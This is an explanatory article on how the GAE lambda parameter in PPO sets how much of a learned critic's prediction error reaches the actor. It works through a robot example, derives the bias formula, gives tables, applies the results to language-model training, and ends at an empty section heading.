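# How the GAE lambda parameter sets how much an actor inherits critic errors

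## What the actor, the critic and lambda do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Many of its methods split the agent into two learned parts, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which a team at OpenAI published in 2017, is one of the most widely used actor-critic methods. Researchers have used it to train simulated robots, game players and language models.

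After each batch of experience, the actor needs a measure of which actions turned out better than usual. PPO normally gets this from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a formula that combines the rewards the agent collected with the critic's predictions of later rewards. Lambda (λ), a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. The critic is usually a neural network and its predictions contain errors, so λ also determines how much of that error reaches the actor.

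### A robot at a fork

A robot with a low battery stands at a fork in a corridor. If it turns right, it immediately finds a wall socket and collects a reward of 5, and the episode (one run of the task) ends. If it turns left, it enters a hallway, walks on to a charging dock and plugs in. The dock works half the time, giving a reward of 20 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, and the episode ends either way. The fork, the hallway and the dock are states. Turning, walking on and plugging in are actions, and the robot has a choice of actions only at the fork.

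A discount factor, gamma (γ), makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 20 at the dock, which arrives two steps after the robot leaves the fork, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2 when the robot turns.

The policy is the actor's rule: a probability for each action in each state. Suppose the robot currently turns left half the time. The true value of a state is the expected discounted reward that this policy would in fact collect from there. That makes the dock worth 10 and the hallway 0.9 × 10 = 9. Turning left is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and turning right 5, so the fork, as the average of the two, is worth 6.55. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state: +1.55 for left, −1.55 for right. (Both quantities belong to a policy as well as to a state. For a robot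 that always turned left, the fork would be worth 8.1 and the left turn would have an advantage of zero, since it would be the average.)

The robot has access only to episodes, not to these figures. In any one episode, the sampled return from a left turn, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, is either 16.2 or 0, and neither is close to 8.1.

### From advantages to a better policy

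The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the actor's parameters so that expected reward rises. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives it from the probability of a whole episode. That probability is a product of the actor's action probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities; taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the actor's terms in the sum depend on the actor's parameters. So nobody needs to differentiate through the corridor or the dock. What remains is an average over sampled actions:

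gradient = average of ∇ log π(a|s) × Â

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the actor chooses action a in state s, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the actor's parameters, and Â is an estimate of the action's advantage. Suppose the actor has one parameter, and increasing it makes the robot more likely to turn left. Under the usual logistic curve, when the chance of turning left is 50%, ∇ log π is +0.5 for a left turn and −0.5 for a right turn. With the true advantages, the expected update is ½ × 0.5 × 1.55 + ½ × (−0.5) × (−1.55) = 0.775, which is positive, so the robot turns left more often.

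PPO restrains how far each batch of experience moves the actor. It makes several passes over a batch before discarding it, to get more out of the data, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated passes with the plain formula often lead to destructively large updates. PPO therefore has the actor maximize the smaller of r × Â and the same product with r clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the agent collected the batch. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage stops increasing the objective once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39. Clipping restrains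 only the size of a step, so an  with the wrong sign still moves the policy in the wrong direction.

### The critic as baseline and as bootstrap

The critic is a learned function V(s) that predicts the discounted reward from state s under the current policy. The critic error, e(s), is the prediction minus the true value. GAE uses V in two places, and an error has a very different effect in each.

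One use is as a baseline, a number to subtract from the return. Without it, every reward in the robot's world is zero or positive, so every action the robot tries becomes either more likely or no less likely, and learning has to rely on some pushes being larger than others. Subtracting the fork's value turns "this brought 5" into "this brought 1.55 less than usual". The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, whatever number b(s) one subtracts, provided it does not depend on the action. For a given state, the extra term averages to

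Σₐ π(a|s) × b(s) × ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) × Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The second uses the fact that the action probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. In the robot's case, the expected update is 0.25 × (8.1 − b) − 0.25 × (5 − b), and b cancels to leave 0.775.

So the critic could predict 100 at the fork and the robot would still, on average, learn the same thing. It would learn it much more slowly. With a baseline of 6.55, single updates range from about −3.3 to +4.8; with a baseline of 100 they range from −50 to +47.5, and the robot needs a great many of them before the 0.775 shows through. (The cancellation is exact for the plain policy gradient. PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so after the policy has moved within a batch, a badly shifted baseline does leave some mark.)

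The critic is also used for bootstrapping, where its prediction for a later state replaces the rewards that follow that state. The robot can turn left, look up V(hallway), and score the turn as 0.9 × V(hallway) without walking to the dock. This removes the randomness at the dock from the estimate. But V(hallway) enters only the score for turning left, so an error in it does not cancel.

Because of this difference, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook does not call a value function a "critic" if it serves only as a baseline. The lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic* quote their reason, that "only through bootstrapping do we introduce bias". PPO researchers use the word more loosely, for a value function used either as a baseline or for bootstrapping.

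### Building the estimate

Suppose the robot's critic correctly predicts 6.55 at the fork and 10 at the dock, but predicts 5 in the hallway, where the true value is 9. The robot turns left, walks on, plugs in, and the dock works.

GAE starts from the TD error (TD for temporal difference), which compares the critic's prediction before a step with its prediction after the step plus whatever reward came in between:

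δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The value after the end of an episode is zero. The three steps of the robot's episode give

- at the fork, δ₀ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 6.55 = −2.05
- in the hallway, δ₁ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4
- at the dock, δ₂ = 20 + 0 − 10 = 10

A TD error is already an estimate of an advantage. With a perfect critic its average is exactly the true advantage, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out, and with an imperfect one it generally isn't. Waiting longer before bootstrapping gives further estimates. The k-step estimate uses k real rewards and then the critic:

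Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

This equals δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. For the left turn, the one-step estimate is −2.05, the two-step estimate is 0.81 × 10 − 6.55 = 1.55, and the three-step estimate, which uses no bootstrapping, is 0.81 × 20 − 6.55 = 9.65.

GAE takes a weighted average of all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. The 2015 paper writes this for episodes without a fixed end. For an episode with D steps remaining, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the form

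Âₜ = (1 − λ)(Âₜ⁽¹⁾ + λÂₜ⁽²⁾ + … + λᴰ⁻²Âₜ⁽ᴰ⁻¹⁾) + λᴰ⁻¹Âₜ⁽ᴰ⁾

The last estimate gets the remaining weight, so the weights sum to one. At λ = 0.95 the robot's three estimates get weights of 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, and their weighted average is 8.68. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as on the robot's left-hand route, the last weight is the outcome weight, which is the share of the action's estimated value that comes from the final reward and not from the critic. It is large here because the episode is short. At the same λ, an action a hundred steps from the end would have an outcome weight of about 0.6%.

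Nobody computes the average this way in practice. The current TD error δₜ appears in every k-step estimate, so its total weight is 1. The next one, δₜ₊₁, appears in all but the one-step estimate, which leaves it a weight of λ, and so on down the episode. Adding the discount gives

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ

and this in turn has a recursive form, Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁, with zero after the last step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives pseudocode that is a single loop running backward through the episode. For the robot γλ = 0.855. The dock gets 10, the hallway gets 4 + 0.855 × 10 = 12.55, and the fork gets −2.05 + 0.855 × 12.55 = 8.68, as before. (The same loop yields training targets for the critic, which may use a λ of its own.)

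### Lambda at 0, 0.95 and 1

At λ = 0 only the first TD error counts, and the left turn scores rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = −2.05. At λ = 1 the TD errors sum to the whole sampled return minus the baseline, 16.2 − 6.55 = 9.65. Repeating these sums for an episode in which the dock is dead, where δ₂ is −10 instead of +10, shows what each setting does over many episodes. The last column is the expected update to the robot's one parameter, including right turns, which score 5 − 6.55 = −1.55 at every λ.

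| λ | Score of left turn, dock works | Score of left turn, dock dead | Average score | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.05 | −2.05 | −2.05 | −0.125 |
| 0.95 | 8.68 | −5.94 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 9.65 | −6.55 | 1.55 | 0.775 |

With λ = 1, the average score equals the true advantage, but individual scores lie more than 16 points apart. With λ = 0, the scores don't scatter at all, but their average is so far off that the robot learns to turn right. With λ = 0.95, the scatter falls by about a tenth and the average misses the true advantage by 0.18, or 5% of the discounted hallway error. That 5% equals 1 − λ, and the match would hold with other numbers too.

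The result at λ = 1 holds only for complete episodes. PPO often collects experience in fixed-length segments (128 steps in the 2017 Atari experiments). When a segment stops before the episode is over, the formula has to end with the critic's prediction for the last state reached, so the estimate still bootstraps even at λ = 1, as Lee notes.

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, each action is the next token (a word or piece of one), and often the only reward, R, arrives when the answer is complete. With no discounting, *TPPO* (2026) writes the advantage estimate for a token as the sum of the changes in the critic's prediction from that token onward, plus R minus the critic's last prediction. A term that comes l tokens later is weighted by λˡ. At λ = 0, a token before the last gets credit only for the change in the critic's prediction across that token. At λ =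 1, it gets R minus the critic's prediction just before that token, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

### Where the method and its default came from

The formula predates its name, and Schulman and colleagues credit it to Kimura and Kobayashi (1998), in *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent actions. Each new TD error updates all the actions still in the record, which is equivalent to the backward loop. The paper focused on imperfect critics, as its subtitle, "Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Value Function", indicates. In the journal version, *An Analysis of Actor-Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*, Kimura and Kobayashi (2000) report that the trace lets the actor follow the gradient of the actual return, with the critic as a baseline. Their agent learned a fairly good policy with a critic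 too inaccurate for conventional actor-critic methods, and learned much faster when the critic was accurate.

"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" (2015) gave the method its general analysis and its name, and tested it on simulated bodies with neural-network actors and critics. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, learning was fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98, averaged over 21 runs. The best range for a walking biped was 0.96 to 0.99, and a biped learning to stand up did about as well at 0.96 as at 1. The paper reports "excessive bias and poor performance" for the one-step setting, λ = 0. It also distinguishes λ from γ, which looks similar in the formula. A γ below 1 biases the gradient of total reward even with a perfect critic, whereas a λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is wrong.

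Two years later the PPO paper set λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 for all three of its families of experiments (two sets of simulated robots, and Atari games). It searched over clipping and penalty settings but not over λ. The pair became the usual default, even in distant fields: *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on controlling an elastic beam, uses it in every experiment. The default is less settled for language models, and *Le Critique* (2026) runs its main experiments at λ = 1. The timing of rewards gives a reason to expect this. The 2015 locomotion tasks paid a reward every hundredth of a second, so even the next few rewards contained information about how the robot was doing. When a language model writes thousands of tokens and is scored only at the end, the critic is the only source of that information before the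 score arrives.

### Inherited bias and actor-critic divergence

Inherited bias is the systematic distortion that critic errors cause in the actor's expected update. In principle, one can measure it by comparing the actor's average update with the update that true values would give. In the robot's case, that means comparing 0.73 or −0.125 with 0.775.

The actor and the critic may also end up with different goals. In actor-critic divergence, the actor pursues something other than what the critic scores highest. The critic takes no actions, so its "goal" here means the states it scores highly. One can test for divergence by checking whether the critic scores the states the actor reaches above the alternatives.

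The robot example shows that inherited bias and actor-critic divergence are different things. At λ = 0, the robot drifts towards the wall socket. The critic also rates the socket higher, since it values the left turn at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the socket gives a reward of 5. Inherited bias is at its greatest, but the actor and critic don't diverge because they share the same mistake. At λ = 1, the robot learns to turn left, while the critic still rates that route below the socket until it corrects its hallway prediction. The actor has inherited none of the critic's error, and the two disagree. Bootstrapping makes the actor follow the critic, including its errors, so evidence that an actor has inherited those errors is, if anything, a reason to expect the two to agree.

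How long either condition lasts depends on the critic's training. If the robot keeps turning left, the critic keeps getting evidence that the hallway is worth 9, and the disagreement fades. But once the robot has learned to turn right, it stops visiting the hallway, and the critic's wrong estimate of 5 can persist indefinitely.

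## Which critic errors reach the actor, and with what weight

At λ = 0.95, the robot's average score for turning left was off by 0.18, exactly 5% of the discounted error in the hallway. This figure follows from a general rule that takes only a few lines of algebra to derive. Two 2026 papers derive the rule as a lemma, in nearly the same steps. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues) uses it to develop a critic-free training method for language-model agents. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues) uses it to prove that PPO converges under certain conditions.

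### The formula, line by line

Write Vπ(s) for the true value of a state, so that the critic's prediction is V(s) = Vπ(s) + e(s). Putting this into the TD error gives

δₜ = [rₜ + γVπ(sₜ₊₁) − Vπ(sₜ)] + γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ)

The part in square brackets is the TD error that a perfect critic would produce. The rest is the critic's error at the next state, discounted by one step, minus its error at the current state.

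GAE adds up TD errors with weights (γλ)ˡ, so it can be split into a sum of the TD errors a perfect critic would give and a sum of the terms due to critic errors. The first sum averages to the true advantage at every λ. Its l = 0 term averages to A(sₜ, aₜ), the advantage of the action just taken. Each later term averages to zero because the policy picks the later actions, and advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices (as +1.55 and −1.55 do at the fork).

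So everything that GAE gets wrong on average sits in the other sum:

Σₗ (γλ)ˡ [γe(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) − e(sₜ₊ₗ)]

Each later state's error turns up twice in it. Take the state k steps ahead. It is the "next state" of the step before it, which contributes its error with weight γ(γλ)ᵏ⁻¹. It is also the "present state" of its own step, which takes the error away again with weight (γλ)ᵏ. What remains is

γ(γλ)ᵏ⁻¹ − (γλ)ᵏ = γᵏλᵏ⁻¹(1 − λ)

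The state the agent is in at time t appears only once, with weight −1. Collecting the terms, and counting l from 0:

E[Âₜ | sₜ, aₜ] − A(sₜ, aₜ) = −e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) Σₗ (γλ)ˡ E[e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ]

E[… | sₜ, aₜ] is the average over everything that may follow when the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ. The critic makes no prediction after an episode ends, so the error there is zero and the sum stops.

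The k-step estimates give a shorter derivation of the coefficient above. Each contains one bootstrapped prediction, γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ), and one baseline, V(sₜ), so its average error is γᵏe(sₜ₊ₖ) − e(sₜ). GAE gives the k-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, and multiplying this weight by γᵏ gives the coefficient of e(sₜ₊ₖ).

In the robot example, the critic's error is −4 at the hallway, one step past the fork. At λ = 0.95, this error has a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and shifts the advantage estimate by −0.18. At λ = 0, the weight is 0.9 and the shift is −3.6, so the estimate is −2.05 instead of the true 1.55. This is the value the robot got from the critic alone.

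### Only differences between actions count

The term −e(sₜ) depends on the state and not on the action, so it drops out of the expected update, as any baseline does. The actor can therefore inherit only the critic's errors about later states.

The part that remains is the distortion of action a in state s, D(s, a) = γ(1 − λ) Σₗ (γλ)ˡ E[e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ]. If D is the same for every action available in a state, it depends only on the state, so it also drops out by the baseline argument. The actor therefore inherits only the differences in D between actions. For the robot at its fork, with each turn at 50%, the inherited bias is 0.25 × (D(left) − D(right)). Turning right ends the episode, so D(right) = 0. At λ = 0.95, D(left) = −0.18, so the bias is 0.25 × (−0.18) = −0.045, which is the gap between the update of 0.73 and the correct 0.775.

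Su and colleagues built a smaller test with few enough possible episodes to enumerate them all. An agent chooses plus or minus twice in a row and earns 1 if the two choices match, 0 otherwise. The critic predicts 0.5 in every state. At the setting they examined, the actor chooses plus 69% of the time, so the true value is 0.69 after a plus and 0.31 after a minus, and the critic's errors are −0.19 and +0.19. The bias the actor inherits is proportional to (1 − λ) times the difference between those two errors. At λ = 0 the bias is −0.020 against a true gradient of 0.040, so half the update disappears. This happens because the critic predicts 0.5 after either first choice, so the one-step score gives the first choice no credit and the agent learns only from the second. At λ = 1 the bias is zero, even though the critic's errors are the same.

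Published bounds on GAE's error can overstate how much critic error the actor inherits. Hu and colleagues show that the estimate's average error is at most (1 + γ − 2γλ)/(1 − γλ) times the critic's largest error. With γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 1.99 at λ = 0, 1.83 at λ = 0.95, and approaches 1 as λ approaches 1. It includes a full 1 for the current state's error, which the actor never inherits because state-only terms cancel, as a lemma in the same paper proves. That extra 1 makes raising λ from 0 to 0.95 appear to achieve almost nothing, and makes even λ = 1 appear to leave a good deal of bias. Without it, the multipliers are 0.99, 0.83 and 0. Su and colleagues state the bound in this form.

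The sharper figure of 0.83 at λ = 0.95 is high even though no single later state has a weight above 5%, because it sums the weights of all later states. The critic's errors reach this total only if they have the same sign in every later state. The total also depends heavily on γ. At the same λ, it is 0.31 when γ = 0.9 and 1 when γ = 1, because a lower γ discounts the critic's errors about distant states along with their rewards.

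In 2015, Schulman and colleagues left open the question of how errors in the critic relate to errors in the policy gradient. An answer would make it possible to train the critic on the errors that affect the gradient. The formula gives part of the answer. Critics are usually trained to minimize mean squared error, which counts an error shared by all actions as heavily as an error about one action. The actor inherits only the second kind, so two critics with very different losses can be equally good for it.

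An experiment by Su and colleagues shows that a much less accurate critic can leave the actor's return almost unchanged. Their agent walks through a chain of eight steps, picks one of two actions at each, and earns 1 whenever it repeats its previous action. They used λ = 0.5, low enough for critic errors to matter, and compared a slow-learning critic, a fast-learning critic and an oracle that always had the true values. Over training, the slow critic's mean squared error was about sixteen times the fast one's (0.94 against 0.06). The final returns were 6.035 with the slow critic, 6.029 with the fast one and 6.030 with the oracle, where the maximum for this type of policy was 6.3. These are averages over 16 runs in which PPO's clipping never took effect. The returns were probably so close because the two states an agent can move to next are nearly symmetric in this chain, so a critic that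 lags behind is wrong by about the same amount in both, and an error shared by both states does not reach the actor.

### The γ-just condition

Schulman and colleagues call an advantage estimate γ-just if substituting it for the true discounted advantage leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. They proved that an estimate is γ-just if it equals a quantity whose average is the true discounted value of the action, minus a quantity that depends only on what happened before the agent took the action. With complete episodes, GAE at λ = 1 has this form because it is the sampled return minus V(sₜ), so it is γ-just even if V is inaccurate.

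The 2015 paper states that the one-step estimate is γ-just only if the critic has the true values. That condition is sufficient but slightly stronger than necessary. The error formula shows that the estimate is also γ-just whenever D(s, a) is the same for every action in each state, which can happen even when the critic is wrong everywhere.

The γ in the name matters because the condition compares an estimate with the gradient of discounted reward. If the designer cares about total reward and uses γ only to reduce noise, that gradient is itself biased, and neither changing λ nor improving the critic will remove the bias. Suppose the robot's γ were 0.7 instead of 0.9. Turning left would then be worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9, just under the 5 from the wall socket. A robot with a perfect critic and λ = 1 would learn to turn right, although the dock gives twice as much reward on average. The error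 formula doesn't capture this bias, because its right-hand side is zero at every λ when e = 0.

Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ in their experiments was well below the best γ, and they suggest this was because λ adds far less bias than γ when the critic is reasonably accurate. They considered bias more dangerous than noise because more samples reduce noise, while an actor that follows a biased gradient can settle on a policy that isn't even a local optimum, however much data it gets. They also interpret λ as a second, steeper discount on a reshaped reward, which is another way to understand the bias it adds.

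### What the cancellation needs

The argument for λ = 1 rests on conditions that a real PPO run meets only partly.

The critic must be fixed before the agent collects the episodes it will score, because V(sₜ) qualifies as a baseline only if it is independent of the action taken at sₜ. If the critic trains on those episodes first, V(sₜ) partly reflects their random outcomes, including the consequences of that action. Schulman and colleagues therefore updated the actor with the old critic and only then trained the critic on the new data. They note that in the extreme case, where the critic first fits the new batch so well that every TD error is zero, every advantage estimate is also zero and the actor learns nothing, whatever λ is.

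The cancellation also holds only on average, over fresh data from the current policy. In the two-choice test, Su and colleagues drew 1,024 separate batches of 64 episodes at λ = 1 and found a typical error of 0.0084 in the update, about a fifth of the true gradient. This error is sampling noise, which larger batches reduce.

Reusing data causes a more serious problem. In PPO's later passes over a batch, the data comes from a slightly older policy, and clipping removes the gradient from some samples. Su and colleagues constructed an example in which the older policy chose the plus action 62% of the time, the current one chose it 69% of the time, and the clipping range was 0.1. At λ = 1, where the critic should add no bias, the expected update had an error of 0.080, twice the size of the true gradient and in the opposite direction, so the actor would have moved the wrong way. They chose these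 settings by hand so that clipping would take effect, which it never did in their own training runs on this task. The test shows that λ = 1 doesn't guarantee a correct update in PPO, but it doesn't measure how often the update goes wrong in practice.

The remaining condition is that episodes run to their end. If the data stops K steps after an action while the episode is still going, the error in the critic's prediction for the last state has weight γᴷλᴷ⁻¹, without the factor (1 − λ) that keeps the other weights small. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.99 for the last action before the cut and 0.57 for an action ten steps before it. In a 128-step segment like those of the original Atari experiments, it exceeds 0.1 for the last 38 actions. A higher λ increases this weight for all but the last action, and at λ = 1 it is about 0.28 or more for every action in the segment.

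Lee handles the boundary with a mask that is 0 on a transition that ends the task and 1 on a transition that only ends data collection. A program that mistakenly writes 0 at a cut-off gives the last state a value of 0. In the formula, this is an error of −Vπ, the negative of the state's true value, at the point in the segment where errors have the most weight.

### An offset, a spike and a plateau

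Three simple shapes of error show what the formula does in practice.

Suppose first that the critic is too high by the same amount c in every state. In a task that never ends, every action leads to states with the same error, so D is the same for all actions and the actor inherits nothing. The error still shifts every advantage estimate by −c(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and a critic that is 10 too high, every advantage comes out 1.68 too low. The actor also inherits nothing if all episodes have the same fixed length, since at any given step every action has the same number of states ahead of it.

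A constant offset does matter if some actions end the episode sooner than others. An action that ends it at once has D = 0, because no states follow. With γ = 1, an action after which the episode lasts n steps in all (counting the action's own step) passes through n − 1 further states and has

D = c(1 − λⁿ⁻¹)

At λ = 0.95 and n = 100 this is 0.994c, nearly the whole offset. A critic that is uniformly too optimistic therefore pushes the actor toward staying in the episode, and one that is uniformly too pessimistic pushes it toward ending the episode. The robot's fork is a mild case, since the right turn ends the episode and the left turn leads to only two more states. At λ = 0, the robot turns right if the critic's values for the hallway and the dock are both 3.5 too low. At λ = 0.95, they would have to be more than 37 too low. Language models normally face this choice between continuing and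 ending an episode, because they end their own episodes by writing the token that closes the answer.

Suppose the critic overrates one state by h and is right everywhere else, and only one of the available actions leads to that state. The TD error on entering the state is γh too high, and the TD error on leaving it is h too low. GAE adds the second error to the action's advantage estimate with weight γλ, so the estimate ends up γh(1 − λ) too high, which is about 5% of h at λ = 0.95 and 1% at λ = 0.99. An error in a single state must therefore be large to mislead the actor. If the action is truly worse than the alternative by 0.2, h has to exceed about 4 at λ = 0.95 before the actor prefers it.

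Raising λ can increase the weight of some spikes, however. With γ = 1, a spike k steps ahead has weight λᵏ⁻¹(1 − λ), which is greatest when λ = (k − 1)/k. For a spike ten steps ahead, the weight is 0 at λ = 0, rises to 0.039 at λ = 0.9, and falls to 0.032 at 0.95 and 0.009 at 0.99. At λ = 0, the critic's prediction for the next state has all the weight. A moderate λ moves some of that weight to later states, so the actor depends less on one prediction and slightly on each of many later ones.

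That trade is a good one as long as the critic's mistakes are unrelated to each other, because overestimates in some states then offset underestimates in others. It does much less good against a plateau, where the critic overrates a run of m consecutive states by the same h. Adding the weights of the m states, with γ = 1, gives

h(1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λᵐ⁻¹) = h(1 − λᵐ)

On a plateau, the correction comes later than it did after the spike, because the agent moves from one overrated state to another. The TD error subtracts h only when the agent leaves the last of these states, and by then its weight has shrunk to λᵐ, where m is the number of states in the plateau. At λ = 0.95, a plateau of 10 states adds 0.40h to the score of the action that leads to it, 50 states add 0.92h, and 100 states add 0.99h. The actor inherits at least half the error once the plateau is 14 states long, or 69 states at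 λ = 0.99.

Schulman and colleagues observe that the bias of a k-step estimate generally shrinks as k grows, because γᵏ scales down the bootstrapped prediction. With γ = 0.99, this effect becomes substantial over a few hundred steps. With γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, γᵏ stays at 1, so a larger k helps only if the estimate extends past the end of the plateau or episode.

A neural network critic is likely to produce plateaus of error because neighbouring states in an episode look alike. Two successive states of a language model differ by one token, so a network that overrates one will tend to overrate the next. The 5% suggested by the spike is therefore a poor guide to how much critic error an actor inherits at the default λ, since how long the errors persist matters at least as much as how large they are.

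### How much of the outcome gets through

The same weights, looked at from the other side, determine how much the real result counts. Suppose that γ = 1 and the only reward, R, arrives at the end of the episode, n steps from the action under evaluation (n = 1 if the action itself brings it). As in the language-model case, every TD error before the last is then only a change in the critic's prediction. The reward enters in the last TD error alone, n − 1 steps after the action, and so with weight λⁿ⁻¹. Regrouping the terms gives

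Âₜ = λⁿ⁻¹R + (1 − λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻²V(sₜ₊ₙ₋₁)] − V(sₜ)

The advantage estimate is a weighted average of the actual outcome R and the critic's later predictions, minus the baseline. R has weight λⁿ⁻¹, and the predictions share the remaining 1 − λⁿ⁻¹, the same expression as for a plateau that fills the whole remaining episode.

| Steps to the reward (n) | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 |
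|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | below 10⁻²² | 0.00004 |

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) notes that for this kind of task, a smaller λ makes the estimate more sensitive to critic error. The table shows that whether a given λ is small depends on episode length. In a 10-step episode with λ = 0.95, the real outcome determines most of an action's score. In a 1,000-step episode with λ = 0.99, the critic determines practically all of the score for actions near the beginning. Actions near the end still get most of their score from the outcome, so in a long answer from a language model, the critic mainly determines the scores of the early tokens, while the last few depend mostly on the reward.

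One can also choose the outcome weight first and derive λ from it. For answers of 8,192 tokens, *Le Critique* set λ to the 8,192nd root of 0.4, about 0.999888, so that the first token's advantage would retain about 40% of the final reward signal. At λ = 0.99, that token would retain about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. A fixed λ chosen for one length will be wrong for answers ten times shorter or longer, and an obvious remedy is to let λ rise with length.

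When the critic misses the difference between two actions, dense rewards preserve more of that difference in the advantage estimates. Suppose one action leads to a total reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the critic makes the same predictions for both futures. The critic's terms cancel between the actions, so the gap between their advantage estimates comes only from real rewards, each weighted by λˡ. At λ = 0.95, the gap is 0.006 if the reward of 1 arrives all at once on the 100th step, but 0.20 if it arrives as 0.01 on each of the 100 steps, because the early rewards count almost fully. Over 10 steps, the corresponding gaps are 0.63 and 0.80.

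Rewards don't appear in the error formula, so a given critic error, such as a plateau of height h, distorts the score equally whether rewards are dense or sparse. Dense rewards help because they carry part of the difference between good and bad actions to the actor without the critic. This is one reason the lambda range that suited the walking biped, 0.96 to 0.99 with a reward every hundredth of a second, may not suit a language model.

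The biped's hundredth of a second is itself a choice, and λ depends on it. *n* counts steps, not seconds. If a designer halves the time between decisions, a reward 100 steps away becomes a reward 200 steps away, and at λ = 0.99 its outcome weight drops from 0.37 to 0.14, although nothing in the task has changed. *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023) examined this for PPO, where the cycle time is the interval between actions. It proposes raising both γ and λ to the power δt/δt₀, where δt is the new cycle time and δt₀ the one for which the designer tuned the original values. By that rule, a λ of 0.95 tuned at 16 milliseconds becomes 0.81 at 64 milliseconds. On a reaching task with δt₀ = 16 milliseconds, settings scaled to the cycle time did better than the standard ones at every cycle time tested. Keeping γ and λ constant made the longer cycle times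 worse. (The final rule rescales the two parameters only for cycle times longer than δt₀, and leaves them alone for shorter ones.)

When a new tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces, every answer also takes more steps, so a λ that suited the old tokenizer will give the critic more weight under the new one.

### Two paths, one overrated

A worked example puts the offset, the length and λ together. An agent chooses between path A, which truly returns 1.0, and path B, which truly returns 0.8. Both take n steps, both pay only at the end, and γ = 1. The critic is right about A, but it overrates every later state of B by 0.5, so it predicts 1.3 where the truth is 0.8. This is a plateau of n − 1 states, and B's apparent worth is

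0.8 + 0.5(1 − λⁿ⁻¹)

The actor's expected update favours whichever path has the higher score. A always scores 1.0. B scores as follows:

| Steps (n) | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

When the walk is ten steps long, the actor prefers A at λ = 0.95 and B at λ = 0.9. When it is twenty steps long, with the same critic and rewards, the actor prefers B even at λ = 0.95.

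B's score is a weighted average of its true value and the critic's estimate, with the outcome weight on the true value. For ten steps at λ = 0.95, the score is 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 1.3 = 0.98. The actor switches to the worse path when the outcome weight falls below 0.6, because the inherited part of the critic's 0.5 error then exceeds the true gap of 0.2. This happens from 6 steps on at λ = 0.9, from 11 at 0.95, and from 52 at 0.99.

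The actor still prefers A, but by only 0.015, when the true gap is 0.2. The expected push towards A is therefore less than a tenth of what it should be, and a few unlucky batches could easily outweigh it. An inherited error can slow learning almost to a stop before it is large enough to make the actor prefer the wrong action.

A smaller overestimate would not reverse the choice. If the critic overrated B by 0.15, it would value B at 0.95, and any mixture of that with B's true value of 0.8 would stay below A's 1.0. In this example, λ below 1 can turn the actor towards the worse path only if the critic ranks the two paths wrongly. If the critic ranks them correctly but gets the values wrong, a low λ changes only how fast the actor learns.

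On path B, the actor learns normally. All the states there share the same error of 0.5, so D is the same for all actions that lead to other states on B without changing the path's length, and it cancels out. An agent could therefore become very good at walking path B while the critic's error makes it keep choosing that path.

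## The objective the actor follows when lambda is below one

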